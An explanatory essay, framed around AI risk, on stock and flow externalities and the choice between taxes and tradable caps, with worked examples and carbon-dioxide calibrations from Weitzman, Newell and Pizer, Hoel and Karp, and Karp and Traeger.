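# Stock and Flow Externalities in AI Risk: What Accumulates and What It Means for Taxes and Caps

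## What stock and flow externalities are

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Some externalities end when the activity stops, while others continue. A noisy machine disturbs the neighbours only while it runs. A coal-fired power station emits carbon dioxide, much of which keeps warming the planet for generations after the station has closed. Phaneuf and Requate (2023) draw the same contrast in *Accumulating Pollutants*, a chapter of their textbook on environmental economics.

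A flow externality, such as noise, is a harm that depends on current activity and ends when the activity does. Carbon dioxide is a stock externality because its harm depends on how much has accumulated, so the harm continues after additions stop. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, classify hazardous waste, pesticides in groundwater and ozone-depleting chemicals as stocks, and airborne particles as a flow. They also give examples of beneficial stocks, including highways and protected wildlife habitats.

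If every company stopped training AI models and shut down the ones it runs, some of the danger might disappear, as noise does, and some might remain, as carbon dioxide does. The distinction matters for policy because the usual economic case for taxing carbon instead of capping it relies on carbon dioxide being a stock.

Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, defines an externality as an effect on someone else that the decision-maker does not consider. Calling AI risk an externality therefore assumes that developers ignore part of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, say that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list costs that AI can shift onto others, including environmental pressure on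 local communities, lost work, and "systemic risks from rapid frontier development", where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models.

Economists have two standard remedies for externalities. A. C. Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity at a rate equal to the harm it does to outsiders. This is a price instrument, which fixes the cost per unit and leaves firms to choose how many units to produce. J. H. Dales proposed capping the activity by issuing a limited number of tradable permits. Because the cap fixes the number of units and the market sets the price of a permit, it is called a quantity instrument. Both remedies have been discussed for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which is mainly about efficiency and sustainability, mentions taxes on data-centre electricity and on the number of calculations each company performs, as well as a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell.

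Such a tax or cap might fall on training runs, model weights, deployment or compute. A training run is the computation that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, using data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Deployment means putting a trained model to use. Compute is the computing power needed for both training and use, and training compute is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

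Legislators already write rules in these terms. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. This covers both a company that answers customers' requests from its own servers and one that publishes the weights for anyone to download.

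### How a stock builds up and decays

One equation describes both pollutants:

S(t) = (1 − δ) S(t−1) + q(t)

S(t) is the stock in year t, and q(t) is the addition during that year. The decay rate δ (delta) is the share of last year's stock that has disappeared by this year. It is 1 for a pure flow, since nothing carries over, and 0 for a stock that never shrinks. LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?* uses the analogy of a bathtub, in which the taps are emissions, the water is the stock and a slow drain is natural removal.

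The table applies the equation to an invented case. The stock starts at zero, and someone adds 100 units in each of the first two years and then stops.

| Year | Addition q | Stock if δ = 1 | Stock if δ = 0.2 | Stock if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 144 | 200 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 115 | 200 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 200 |

With δ = 1, the harm is gone in the first year without additions. With δ = 0, it stays at its peak permanently, so a ban in year 3 prevents further harm but doesn't undo any. In the middle column, about half of the peak remains three years after the last addition. "Stock" and "flow" are therefore two ends of a scale, and most real cases fall somewhere between them.

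The effect of slowing the additions depends on δ. In the δ = 0.2 column, cutting the year 3 addition by nearly two thirds, from 100 units to 36, would only have held the stock at its year 2 level of 180. At δ = 1, the same cut removes nearly two thirds of the harm at once. Carbon dioxide behaves more like the middle column. LSE reports that global emissions fell by 5.2% in 2020, during the pandemic, and rebounded by 6% the year after. Even in 2020, people added the gas faster than nature removed it, so the stock kept growing.

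Pollutants already in the atmosphere span almost the whole range from flow to stock. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives lifetimes of weeks for aerosols (fine airborne particles), about 10 years for methane, about 100 years for nitrous oxide and about 10,000 years for hexafluoroethane, an industrial gas. A lifetime here is the time a quantity takes to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Converting those lifetimes into yearly decay rates gives practically 1 for aerosols, roughly 0.1 for methane, 0.01 for nitrous oxide and 0.0001 for hexafluoroethane. The classification also depends on the length of the accounting period, so aerosols are a flow when counting in years but a stock when counting in hours.

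Carbon dioxide has no single δ, because plants, the ocean, sea-floor sediments and the weathering of rock take up carbon at very different speeds. Removal is fast at first and then slows. Half of a given year's emissions have left the air after about 30 years, according to *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), which would imply a decay rate of 2.3% a year. If that rate held, about one ten-billionth of the gas would remain after a thousand years. The IPCC figure for a large pulse of emissions is 15 to 40%, so a constant δ understates how much carbon dioxide remains in the long run. Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2*, simulated 100,000 years of removal. Depending on total emissions, three quarters of the added gas took between 197 and 1,820 years to leave the air, counted from the peak, and about 4.3% was still there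 at the end of the simulation.

### Why a tax and a cap can differ

A regulator who knows all the relevant costs can get the same result with a tax or a cap. In an invented example, the q-th unit of an activity is worth 50 − 2q dollars to the firms that carry it out, so the tenth is worth 30 dollars and the eleventh 28. Firms that must cut back give up the least valuable units first, so each further unit they give up costs them 2 dollars more than the one before. The benefit lost by giving up one more unit is the marginal cost of restriction, and the rate at which it rises is its slope, c, which here is 2. Marginal damage is the harm done by one more unit, and it rises with slope b. In this example it is 20 + q dollars, so b = 1.

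The tenth unit is worth 30 dollars and does 30 dollars of harm. Each unit after that does more harm than it is worth. The regulator can set a tax of 30 dollars, and firms will stop at the tenth unit because the next is worth less to them than the tax. Or the regulator can issue ten permits, which will trade at 30 dollars. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the 1974 article that opened the modern debate, Weitzman calls this a "formal identity" between the two instruments under complete knowledge.

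The tax and the cap stop giving the same result when the regulator has to choose before knowing what restriction will cost. Regulators normally lack this knowledge because, as Weitzman observes, even the engineers closest to production cannot say beforehand which method will be cheapest. If every unit turns out to be worth 2 dollars more than the regulator expected, firms expand to eleven units under the tax, while under the cap they stay at ten and the permit price rises to 32 dollars.

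Hsu uses the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 to illustrate the opposite kind of shock. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by 6.6% in the United States and by 7.2% in the European Union. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit scheme for power stations in nine north-eastern states, the auction price dropped by 30% between June and September 2009, because demand for permits fell while their number stayed fixed. A tax would have kept up the incentive to cut emissions while cutting was cheap. Hsu grants that the reverse is true in a boom, when permits become scarce and expensive and the pressure to cut grows.

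### Weitzman's result for a flow

Neither a cap nor a tax gives the best outcome after a shock. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) explains in its review of the argument that activity doesn't respond under a cap and responds too much under a tax. In the example, when every unit is worth 2 dollars more than expected, the best level of activity is 10.67 units. The cap keeps activity at 10 units and the tax lets it rise to 11, so the tax comes closer.

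If marginal damage rises more steeply, at b = 3, but still passes through 30 dollars at ten units, the same tax and cap are right in expectation, and firms respond to the shock as before. But the best level is now 10.4 units, and the cap comes closer to it than the tax does. The loss under each policy is the area of a triangle between the two marginal curves, which equals half of (b + c) times the square of the gap between the actual level and the best one.

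| After a shock of +2 dollars per unit | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best level of activity | 10.67 | 10.40 |
| Level under the cap | 10 | 10 |
| Level under the tax | 11 | 11 |
| Loss under the cap, dollars | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Loss under the tax, dollars | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Advantage of the tax, dollars | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A shock of −2 dollars gives the same losses, with the directions reversed. Weitzman derived the general rule. In the notation used here, and in the form to which Newell and Pizer reduce it, it reads:

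advantage of a tax over a cap = (σ² / 2c²) × (c − b)

σ² is the variance of the cost shock, a measure of how far the true cost of restriction tends to lie from the regulator's estimate. If the shock is +2 or −2 dollars with equal chance, σ² = 4. With c = 2 the first factor is 4/8, or 0.5. For b = 1 the second factor is 1, and the tax is ahead by 0.5. For b = 3 it is −1, and the cap is ahead by 0.5. Both results match the table.

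Newell and Pizer split the advantage of a tax into a gain and a loss, which helps show where the formula comes from. Under a tax, firms do more of the activity when it is unusually valuable and less when it is not. That flexibility is worth σ²/2c on average, or 1 dollar in the example. But it also makes the level of activity fluctuate, and when marginal damage is rising, the extra harm at eleven units exceeds the harm avoided at nine. The average extra damage is bσ²/2c², which here is 0.5 when b = 1 and 1.5 when b = 3. A tax is better when the gain from flexibility exceeds this extra damage, which happens whenever c is larger than b.

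If each additional unit does about the same harm as the last, a tax equal to that harm charges firms for the damage they do, and they can choose the amount themselves. If harm rises steeply past some point, the amount matters most, and a cap limits it directly. Weitzman gives the example of a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming. He also describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for them would draw the cheapest operators, but it might not bring enough flights, which would be disastrous.

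The slope c strongly affects how much the choice of instrument matters. When the marginal cost of restriction is very steep, firms hardly change their behaviour in response to a shock, so the tax and the cap perform almost equally well. With b = 1, σ² = 4 and c = 20, the tax leads by less than 0.1. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the tax causes a large swing in activity. With the same b and σ², the cap leads by 4 at c = 0.5, and its lead grows without limit as c approaches zero. The tax's lead never exceeds 0.5, which it reaches at c = 2, the value in the example. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and took it as a reason why planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities, as protection against very bad mistakes.

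Uncertainty about damage does not appear in the formula. Firms respond to their own costs and to the tax, so a mistaken estimate of the harm makes a tax and a cap worse by the same amount. This changes if uncertainty about damage is correlated with uncertainty about firms' costs. If restriction tends to be expensive when it is most valuable, firms under a tax cut back least when cuts matter most, which strengthens the case for a cap.

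Weitzman also assumes that the regulator cannot revise the policy as soon as costs become known. If revision were instant and costless, the choice between a tax and a cap would not matter. The formula is an approximation that holds when shocks are modest and both marginal curves are nearly straight over the range in which activity varies.

For carbon dioxide, the most important restriction in Weitzman's model is that it covers only one year. His b measures how this year's harm rises with this year's activity, which captures all the harm only when δ = 1, meaning that nothing carries over to the next year. For a stock, Newell and Pizer multiply b by a persistence factor to include the later years in which today's addition still does damage.

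## Why the carbon stock favours a tax over a cap

Newell and Pizer conclude that a tax is much better than a cap for carbon dioxide, even though the persistence factor favours a cap. Gordon (2024), in *Carbon Taxes*, notes an apparent consensus among economists for a carbon tax but gives reasons to prefer caps. One is that a tax high enough to cover the worldwide harm would far exceed the rate that suits any single country.

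Newell and Pizer keep Weitzman's setting, including costs that depend on this year's activity, but make each year's damage ½bS², where S is the stock. One more unit in the stock adds bS to that year's damage, so b is still the slope of marginal damage. For carbon dioxide, they measure S as the excess over the pre-industrial level, which they treat as harmless.

In this model the best tax and the best cap lead to the same average emissions in every year, so comparing them doesn't show how far to cut. Kaufman (2026), in *What economists just don't get about climate change*, complains that economists look for the cheapest way to cut the next ton, while most advocates of climate policy want to put the whole economy on a path towards zero. That dispute is about which path to take, whereas Newell and Pizer ask which instrument works better when surprises occur along a given path.

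### How persistence enters the formula

A cap keeps both emissions and the carbon stock on plan. A tax lets firms adjust their emissions after a shock, and that flexibility is still worth σ²/2c on average. The whole gain comes in the year of the shock, but the extra damage from departing from the plan lasts longer because carbon stays in the atmosphere.

In the earlier invented example, c = 2 and shocks are 2 dollars in either direction, so firms end up one unit above or below the plan. If the harm instead comes from a stock with δ = 0.2, an overshoot of one unit leaves the stock 1 unit above plan in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 0.64 in the third.

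As with a flow, the extra damage is on average b/2 times the square of the deviation. It is therefore b/2 in the first year, 0.64 times that amount in the second and 0.41 times in the third. Economists also give later harm less weight, using a discount rate r. At r = 5%, each year's extra damage counts for 0.64/1.05, or 61%, as much as the previous year's. The total over all years is 2.56 times the first year's extra damage.

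This multiplier is the persistence factor Ω. Newell and Pizer also let b grow at a rate g, because a larger population and economy have more to lose. The sum is then

Ω = (1 + r) / [(1 + r) − (1 − δ)²(1 + g)]

and the advantage of using a tax in a given year, if shocks in different years are unrelated, is

advantage of a tax over a cap = (σ² / 2c²) × (c − bΩ)

When δ = 1, Ω equals 1 and the formula reduces to Weitzman's. The next table uses the values from the invented example (b = 1, c = 2, σ² = 4), sets r = 5% and g = 0, and varies only the decay rate. The third row uses Newell and Pizer's decay rate for carbon dioxide.

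| Decay rate δ | Persistence factor Ω | Advantage of the tax, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | −0.28 |
| 0.0083 | 15.8 | −6.89 |
| 0 | 21 | −9.50 |

The tax does better than the cap only for the pure flow. For given slopes, persistence favours the cap, so the long time carbon dioxide stays in the air counts against a tax. Hoel and Karp (2001) separately reached the same conclusion in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*. A cap's main attraction is exact control of the stock, which is worth less if the stock decays quickly or the regulator discounts the future heavily.

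Shocks that last also favour the cap. If an economic boom pushes emissions above plan this year, it will probably do so next year too, adding to the first overshoot. Two separate one-unit overshoots do extra damage proportional to 1² + 1², or 2. If the second comes on top of the first, the stock is two units above plan and the extra damage is proportional to 2², or 4. Newell and Pizer therefore multiply bΩ by a correlation factor, which is 1 in the first year, when there are no earlier shocks to add to, and grows afterwards. They estimate that shocks have a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. At that value, with carbon's slow decay and a stable cost slope, their formula gives a factor of nearly 9 in the long run.

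### The numbers for carbon dioxide

Newell and Pizer's estimates, from the May 2000 revision of their paper, are in 1998 dollars and tons of carbon. One ton of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. They started their estimate of the damage slope from a survey of climate experts, whose median answer was that 3°C of warming would cost 1.85% of world output, or 546 billion dollars a year. Fitting the curve ½bS² to this figure gives b = 8.7 × 10⁻¹³ dollars per ton, per ton. At that slope, a billion extra tons in the air would raise the yearly harm from one more ton by less than a tenth of a cent.

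The cost slope, c = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, is an average across ten economic models, so a billion-ton cut in emissions would raise the marginal cost of restriction by 160 dollars.

With δ = 0.83%, r = 5% and g = 2.5%, the persistence factor is

Ω = 1.05 / (1.05 − 0.9917² × 1.025) ≈ 25

Multiplying b by 25 gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹, still far below c. b would have to be about 7,300 times larger for a tax and a cap to tie over one year, or about 184,000 times larger if the harm lasted only a year. Persistence removes most of the tax's margin, but the tax still ranks above the cap.

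Over one year, the tax brings 520 million dollars more in net benefits than the best cap. Newell and Pizer don't list the gain and the loss separately, but their inputs imply that flexibility is worth a little over 500 million dollars and that the extra damage costs only about 70,000 dollars. The best cap would bring net benefits of 225 million dollars compared with no policy, so the tax brings more than three times as much. They repeated the comparison for longer-lasting policies.

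| Length of policy | Advantage of the tax, billions of 1998 dollars | Advantage as a multiple of the cap's net benefit | Increase in b needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.52 | 2.3 | 7,300 times |
| 5 years | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2,000 times |
| 10 years | 11 | 3.8 | 1,200 times |
| 20 years | 21 | 2.7 | 680 times |
| 40 years | 35 | 1.2 | 360 times |

The tax's total advantage grows with the length of the policy, but the margin of safety in the last column shrinks. Over time, b rises with the economy, better technology lowers c, and correlated overshoots accumulate. Newell and Pizer infer that a cap would eventually become better, even though a tax is better now.

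A low discount rate also narrows the tax's advantage. At r = 2%, with their other inputs unchanged, Ω is 85 and b would have to be about 2,200 times larger for a tax and a cap to tie over one year. Below roughly 0.8%, the later damages have no finite sum, and a cap is better however small b is. Newell and Pizer set such cases aside as unrealistic, partly because they imply that the best long-run stock is zero. They acknowledge that anyone who cares enough about the future can prefer caps, and suggest this as one reason caps have remained popular in the climate debate.

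### Why one year's emissions change so little

Newell and Pizer put the excess carbon in the air at 170 billion tons. People were adding 5 billion tons a year, not counting the part that nature removes quickly. Even a year without any restriction would therefore raise the stock, and the yearly harm from one more ton, by only about 3%.

The size of the stock, S, doesn't appear in the formula for the tax's advantage, but it helps determine b. One more ton does bS of harm in a year, so b is that harm divided by S. For a given harm per ton, a larger existing stock means a smaller b, and so a flatter slope.

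In their model, the lifetime harm from one more ton, discounted to the present, is about 9 dollars. Their inputs imply that it would be only 11 cents higher if the world emitted the full 5 billion tons that year than if it emitted nothing. The marginal cost of restriction runs from zero for the first ton cut to 800 dollars for the last. A tax close to 9 dollars is therefore nearly correct however much firms choose to emit, whereas a cap set at the wrong level could force very expensive cuts or leave cheap ones unmade. A pure flow has no earlier stock, so if its damage followed the same kind of curve, marginal damage would rise from zero to its maximum within a single year's emissions.

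Slow decay raises Ω, which favours a cap, but it also lets a large stock build up, which flattens marginal damage over the range of one year's additions. With steady additions, the stock can reach at most 1/δ times the yearly flow, or about 120 times at carbon's decay rate. A new stock that hardly decays would have a high Ω but would not yet have grown large.

All this assumes that damage rises smoothly. Newell and Pizer also consider thresholds beyond which it rises much faster, for example if the polar ice caps melted and the sea rose. A threshold steepens b from the year the stock reaches it. How much this affects today's choice depends on how much of today's overshoot will be left by then, and on how heavily the regulator discounts that year. At their decay and discount rates, a given increase in b counts about half as much if it comes in ten years as it would today, and about 4% as much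 if it comes in fifty. They conclude that a distant threshold is compatible with a tax now and a cap later, while a near one tends to favour a cap now.

However, a tax need not have a single rate. Kaplow (2010) argues in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* that where expected marginal damage rises nonlinearly, the tax rate should follow the same curve. A permit scheme could achieve the same price by adjusting the number of permits.

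### A test that needs no damage estimate

Because the damage slope is the least certain of these numbers, Newell and Pizer looked for a way to choose between a tax and a cap without knowing it. They found that they could use the size of the cut that a regulator thinks best. A steep slope favours a cap, but when the existing stock is large, it also makes each ton very harmful and so calls for deep cuts.

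Under their formula, a one-year tax and a one-year cap do equally well when bΩ = c. If b is that steep and all emissions stop, one more ton would still do about bΩ × S of lifetime harm, or c × S, because of the existing stock S. Eliminating the last ton of emissions costs c times the yearly flow. Since S is 34 times that flow, the harm is about 34 times the cost, and the best policy is to stop emitting altogether. Anyone who prefers a one-year cap on carbon dioxide should therefore also want emissions to end immediately.

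Over twenty years, a smaller increase in b is enough to make the tax and the cap equally good, but with their carbon estimates even that slope implies zero emissions from the start. To see whether the link holds more widely, they tried 29,196 combinations of growth rates, discount rates, decay rates and starting stocks. They assumed that cost shocks never fade, which favours caps. The tax was better whenever the best initial cut was below about 40%, provided that the stock was at least twenty times the yearly flow and the slopes b and c were not diverging by more than 10% a year. Above 40%, either instrument may be better.

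When the starting stock is small, little harm has built up, so a regulator can reasonably begin with mild cuts even if the damage slope is steep. Rapid divergence is an exception because a damage slope that is flat today may become steep while the policy is still in force. In that case, the best first-year cut is modest, but a cap does better over the full twenty years.

Newell and Pizer applied the test to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped emissions from industrialised countries. They calculated that it would lower the amount of carbon entering the atmospheric stock by about 5.5%, far below the 40% mark. They argued that governments should have used flexible, price-based policies if that target was right, and that the cuts were much too small if the danger called for rigid caps. In the paper's 1998 abstract, they recommend more generally either permits that quickly stabilise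 the stock or fees that gradually slow its growth.

More recent estimates of the best cut are closer to the test's threshold. Using four sets of assumptions about warming and damage, Karp and Traeger estimate that the best level of emissions for 2020 was between 27% and 45% below the level without any policy. At the lower end of that range the test still favours a tax, if its other conditions hold, but at the upper end it is inconclusive.

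### How often the regulator revises the policy

In Newell and Pizer's model, the regulator chooses a path for the tax or the cap and keeps to it. Hoel and Karp compared this with a regulator who can revise the policy at the start of each period after seeing how large the stock has become. They also varied the length of the period, during which the policy and the cost shock stay constant. The table gives the highest ratio of b to c at which a tax is still better than a cap, for a discount rate of 3% and a decay rate of 0.5%. Their estimates of the actual ratio for greenhouse gases were 0.000014 and 0.00002.

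| Length of period | Path fixed in advance | Policy revised each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.40 | 50 |
| 1 year | 0.040 | 0.54 |
| 10 years | 0.0044 | 0.0090 |
| 25 years | 0.0021 | 0.0028 |

Longer periods favour the cap. If a shock lasts ten years instead of one, firms benefit from the tax's flexibility for ten times as long, but the stock also ends up ten times as far from its planned level, and the extra damage depends on the square of that distance. For very short periods the tax is always better, though its advantage shrinks towards zero as the period shortens.

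Being able to revise the policy favours the tax, because after an overshoot the regulator can raise the next period's tax and bring the stock back towards the plan. Under a cap, the stock is already where the regulator expected it, so revision adds nothing in this model. With yearly periods, revision makes the tax's limit about 13 times higher.

Even the lowest limit in the table is about a hundred times the larger of the two estimates. With yearly periods, the tax would still be better than the cap even if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, with or without revision. These results assume that the shocks in different periods are unrelated.

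In the models so far, the regulator also knows the slope of the marginal cost of restriction and is unsure only how high that cost is. Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, made the slope itself uncertain. The ranking then depends directly on the size of the stock, and a larger stock favours the cap. When the stock is dangerously high, the regulator wants a reliable reduction, but a tax determines only the average reduction.

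The analysis used three levels of damage, in which doubling the carbon in the air from its 1990 level of 800 billion tons reduces world output by 1%, 5% or 30%. With the two lower levels of damage, the tax was better at every stock considered, up to 2,000 billion tons. With the highest, the cap was better once the stock passed about 1,350 billion tons. But if damage were that severe, the best policy would hold the stock near 900 billion tons, so a regulator who followed it would never reach the range where the cap is better.

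### Higher damage estimates and the slope

Estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide have risen a great deal since Newell and Pizer wrote. Their figure of 9 dollars per ton of carbon is about 2.50 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. CBS News reported an estimate of 185 dollars, 3.6 times the official United States figure at the time. The study described in UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* put the harm at just over 280 dollars by including effects that earlier estimates had missed. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimated more than 1,200 dollars, using global temperature, which tracks extreme weather more closely than the national temperatures used in earlier work.

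Researchers have also estimated the cost of single kinds of damage. *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (Jacobo, 2026) reports that one team added 46.20 dollars for harm to the ocean, which brought its total to 97.20 dollars. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) covers a study that estimated that lost productivity among workers in the heat adds 41 dollars to the usual estimates.

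These figures measure the level of marginal damage, which determines how high a tax or how tight a cap should be. The choice between a tax and a cap depends on its slope, b. If every ton did 280 dollars of harm regardless of how many others were emitted, b would be zero and a tax of 280 dollars would be exactly right.

Level and slope can even move in opposite directions. In one of Karp and Traeger's scenarios, damage is zero at 1°C of warming but reaches 5% of world output at 3°C, which makes the damage slope about five times steeper than in their baseline. Yet at their lower discount rate, the harm from a ton falls from $55 to $49, because the best policy keeps temperatures low, where the steeper curve lies below the baseline one.

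In Newell and Pizer's model, however, a higher level of damage implies a steeper slope, because damage starts from zero at the pre-industrial stock and b alone sets its scale. If the whole increase in the estimates came from b, a figure of 280 dollars would mean a slope about 110 times steeper than theirs, which is still far too shallow for a tax and a cap to tie at any policy length in their table. A figure of 1,200 dollars would mean a slope about 490 times steeper, which is less than the 680 times needed for a tie over twenty years but more than the 360 times needed over forty. Both multiples are too high, since inflation and the growth of the stock account for part of the increase. Still, the highest damage estimates could make a tax and a cap perform about equally well when the policy is fixed for forty years.

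Direct estimates of the slope have risen less. Karp and Traeger's baseline ratio of b to c is 0.000052, about ten times Newell and Pizer's. With yearly periods and a 1.5% discount rate, Karp and Traeger's formula for the lifetime harm from a ton gives a slope about 56 times that of a single year's harm, but still only about 0.3% of c. They accept that the slope is this small, but they object to the case for a tax because a lasting change in technology shifts the whole marginal damage curve as well as the cost curve.

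## How lasting technology shocks weaken the case for a tax

Suppose someone invents a cheaper replacement for coal. The marginal cost of cutting emissions falls below what the regulator expected, and it stays lower in later years because the invention remains available. People will then emit less than the regulator planned for, leaving a smaller stock. One more ton does less harm when the stock is smaller, so a ton emitted today will do less lifetime harm than the regulator assumed. Karp and Traeger base their objection on this link between the cost curve and the damage curve, which a lasting shock moves in the same direction.

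The two changes have opposite effects on the best level of emissions. Cheaper restriction is a reason to emit less now, but the lower harm per ton is a reason to cut less deeply. Firms under a tax respond only to their own costs, so they cut too much. Under a cap they do not change their emissions at all, and this mistake gets smaller as the best cut gets smaller.

Weitzman had already noted that a cap becomes more attractive relative to a tax when costs and damage are correlated. For a flow pollutant, this correlation depends on circumstances. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, repeats the economist Robert Stavins's example that ozone is more expensive to prevent on sunny days, when more people are outdoors to breathe it. For a stock pollutant, the correlation arises whenever cost shocks last, so Karp argues that economists should treat correlated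 costs and damage as the leading case.

### When the shift outweighs the slopes

Suppose the value to firms of one more unit changes unexpectedly by Δ, and the lifetime harm from that unit changes by φΔ as a result. Then φ (phi) is how far the damage curve shifts for each dollar the cost curve shifts. In this one-period model, b is the slope of lifetime harm, which corresponds to bΩ in Newell and Pizer's formula.

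If firms change their activity by x units, the value of one more unit changes by Δ − cx and the harm it does changes by φΔ + bx. The best x makes these equal:

x = (1 − φ)Δ / (b + c)

Under a tax, firms choose x = Δ/c. Under a cap, x = 0. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best level, so the tax wins if the best change is more than half of Δ/c. Rearranged, that condition is

b/c + 2φ < 1

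Karp and Traeger reach the same condition by comparing the loss triangles. The condition reduces to Weitzman's rule when φ = 0. If φ is above 0.5, a cap is better than a tax no matter how flat the damage curve is.

In the earlier hypothetical example, c = 2 and the regulator aims for ten units with a tax of 30 dollars. Now suppose that damage is flat (b = 0) at 30 dollars per unit and that an invention lowers the value of every unit by 2 dollars.

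| After a shock of −2 dollars per unit | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit, dollars | 30.00 | 29.60 | 28.80 |
| Best level of activity | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Level under the tax | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Level under the cap | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss under the tax, dollars | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Loss under the cap, dollars | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The loss from the tax is a sixteenth of the loss from the cap at φ = 0.2, but more than twice the loss from the cap at φ = 0.6, even though the damage curve is still flat.

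For carbon, b can be close to zero but not zero. If b were zero, a smaller stock would not lower the harm from a ton, and φ would be zero too. The objection therefore depends on a very small slope producing a large shift, which can happen if the shock lasts long enough.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate over price*, illustrate why duration matters. They fix the total that firms may emit over several periods and look for the cheapest way to spread it out. If a shock makes cutting emissions unusually expensive in this period only, firms should emit more now and less later. With nine periods still to come, nine tenths of the shock should go into emissions and a tenth into the price. A tax comes close to that. If the shock is permanent, every later period is just as expensive, so postponing cuts saves nothing.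 The best emissions path is then the one the regulator would have chosen without the shock, and the whole shock goes into the price, as it does under a cap.

Their second example brings in damage, which depends on total emissions over N years, with no decay or discounting. One year's emissions barely change the total, but a permanent shock changes emissions in all the remaining years. Working out φ for this example gives

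φ = b(N − 1) / [c + b(N − 1)]

where b is now the slope of damage from the total. Allowing for the way later emissions adjust, the tax wins only if b is less than c/N. If b is a hundredth of c, φ is 0.08 for a ten-year problem and the tax wins easily. At 100 years φ is just under 0.5 and the two instruments tie. At 200 years φ is 0.67 and the cap wins. The slope c/N is that of the cost of cutting the total when firms spread the cuts over all N years. Parsons and Taschini conclude that when shocks are permanent, the fact that a pollutant is a stock gives no reason to presume that a tax is better.

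Newell and Pizer's correlation factor, which accounts for overshoots that build on one another, also favours a cap when shocks last. Karp and Zhang (2005), in *Regulation of Stock Externalities with Correlated Abatement Costs*, studied a regulator who learns about costs over time. According to Karp and Traeger, that paper showed that correlated shocks favour caps even when the regulator revises the policy, but did not explain why.

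### Why slow diffusion raises φ

New technologies take time to spread, so Karp and Traeger assume that firms adopt a share α of an invention in the policy period when it appears and the rest in the next. This period's cost curve therefore shifts by only α times the full effect. The damage curve still shifts by the full amount, because it depends on future emissions, which reflect the whole invention. Slower initial adoption therefore raises φ, the ratio of the damage shift to the cost shift. For example, if φ is 0.2 with immediate adoption, it rises to 0.6 when firms adopt only a third of the invention at first, which moves the case from the middle column of the table to the last.

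When φ reaches 1, the best response to the shock is to leave emissions unchanged, so a cap is exactly right. When φ is above 1, a clean invention makes it best to emit slightly more today, because future emissions will be so much lower. Karp and Traeger prove that for any damage slope above zero, there is a rate of diffusion slow enough for a cap to outperform a tax.

### The calibration for carbon

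The condition in their multi-year model has the same form as the one-period condition, except that the slope term is discounted by one period because emissions join the stock only in the next period. The slope and φ are assumptions in the one-period model, but in the multi-year model they follow from the yearly damage curve, the discount rate and the persistence of shocks.

Karp and Traeger model carbon with five-year policy periods, a discount rate of 1.5% and permanent shocks. They treat warming as proportional to cumulative emissions, so the stock never decays. In the first case, the baseline, every trillion tons of carbon warms the planet by 1.65°C, and 2°C of warming costs about 1% of world output. The second case raises the warming to 2.5°C per trillion tons. The third uses the steeper damage curve described earlier, and the fourth combines both changes.

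| Share of an invention adopted within five years | Baseline | More warming | Steeper damage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Tax | Tax | Tax | Cap |
| Half | Tax | Cap | Cap | Cap |
| A quarter | Cap | Cap | Cap | Cap |
| Share at which the two tie | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.8 | above 1 |

In the baseline with immediate adoption, the paper's formulas give a slope term of 0.014 and a φ of 0.15. Extra emissions in a single period hardly affect the harm from a ton, while a permanent change in technology affects it about ten times as much. The tax is still better than the cap because 0.014 + 2 × 0.15 is well below 1. When firms adopt only a quarter of the invention at first, φ is 0.6, which raises the sum above 1 and makes the cap better.

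Karp and Traeger compared carbon emissions with the number of green patents and estimated the actual share at about 0.3. That is almost exactly the share at which a tax and a cap perform equally well in the baseline, and it favours a cap in the other three cases. With a discount rate of 0.5%, a cap is better than a tax in all four cases, even if adoption is immediate.

They had no good estimate of the size of the shocks, so they could not put a dollar value on choosing the wrong instrument. They could still compare the two instruments' losses relative to the outcome under a fully informed regulator. In the baseline, their formula implies that the cap's loss is about 26 times the tax's when adoption is immediate, and about 0.4 times the tax's when firms adopt a quarter at first.

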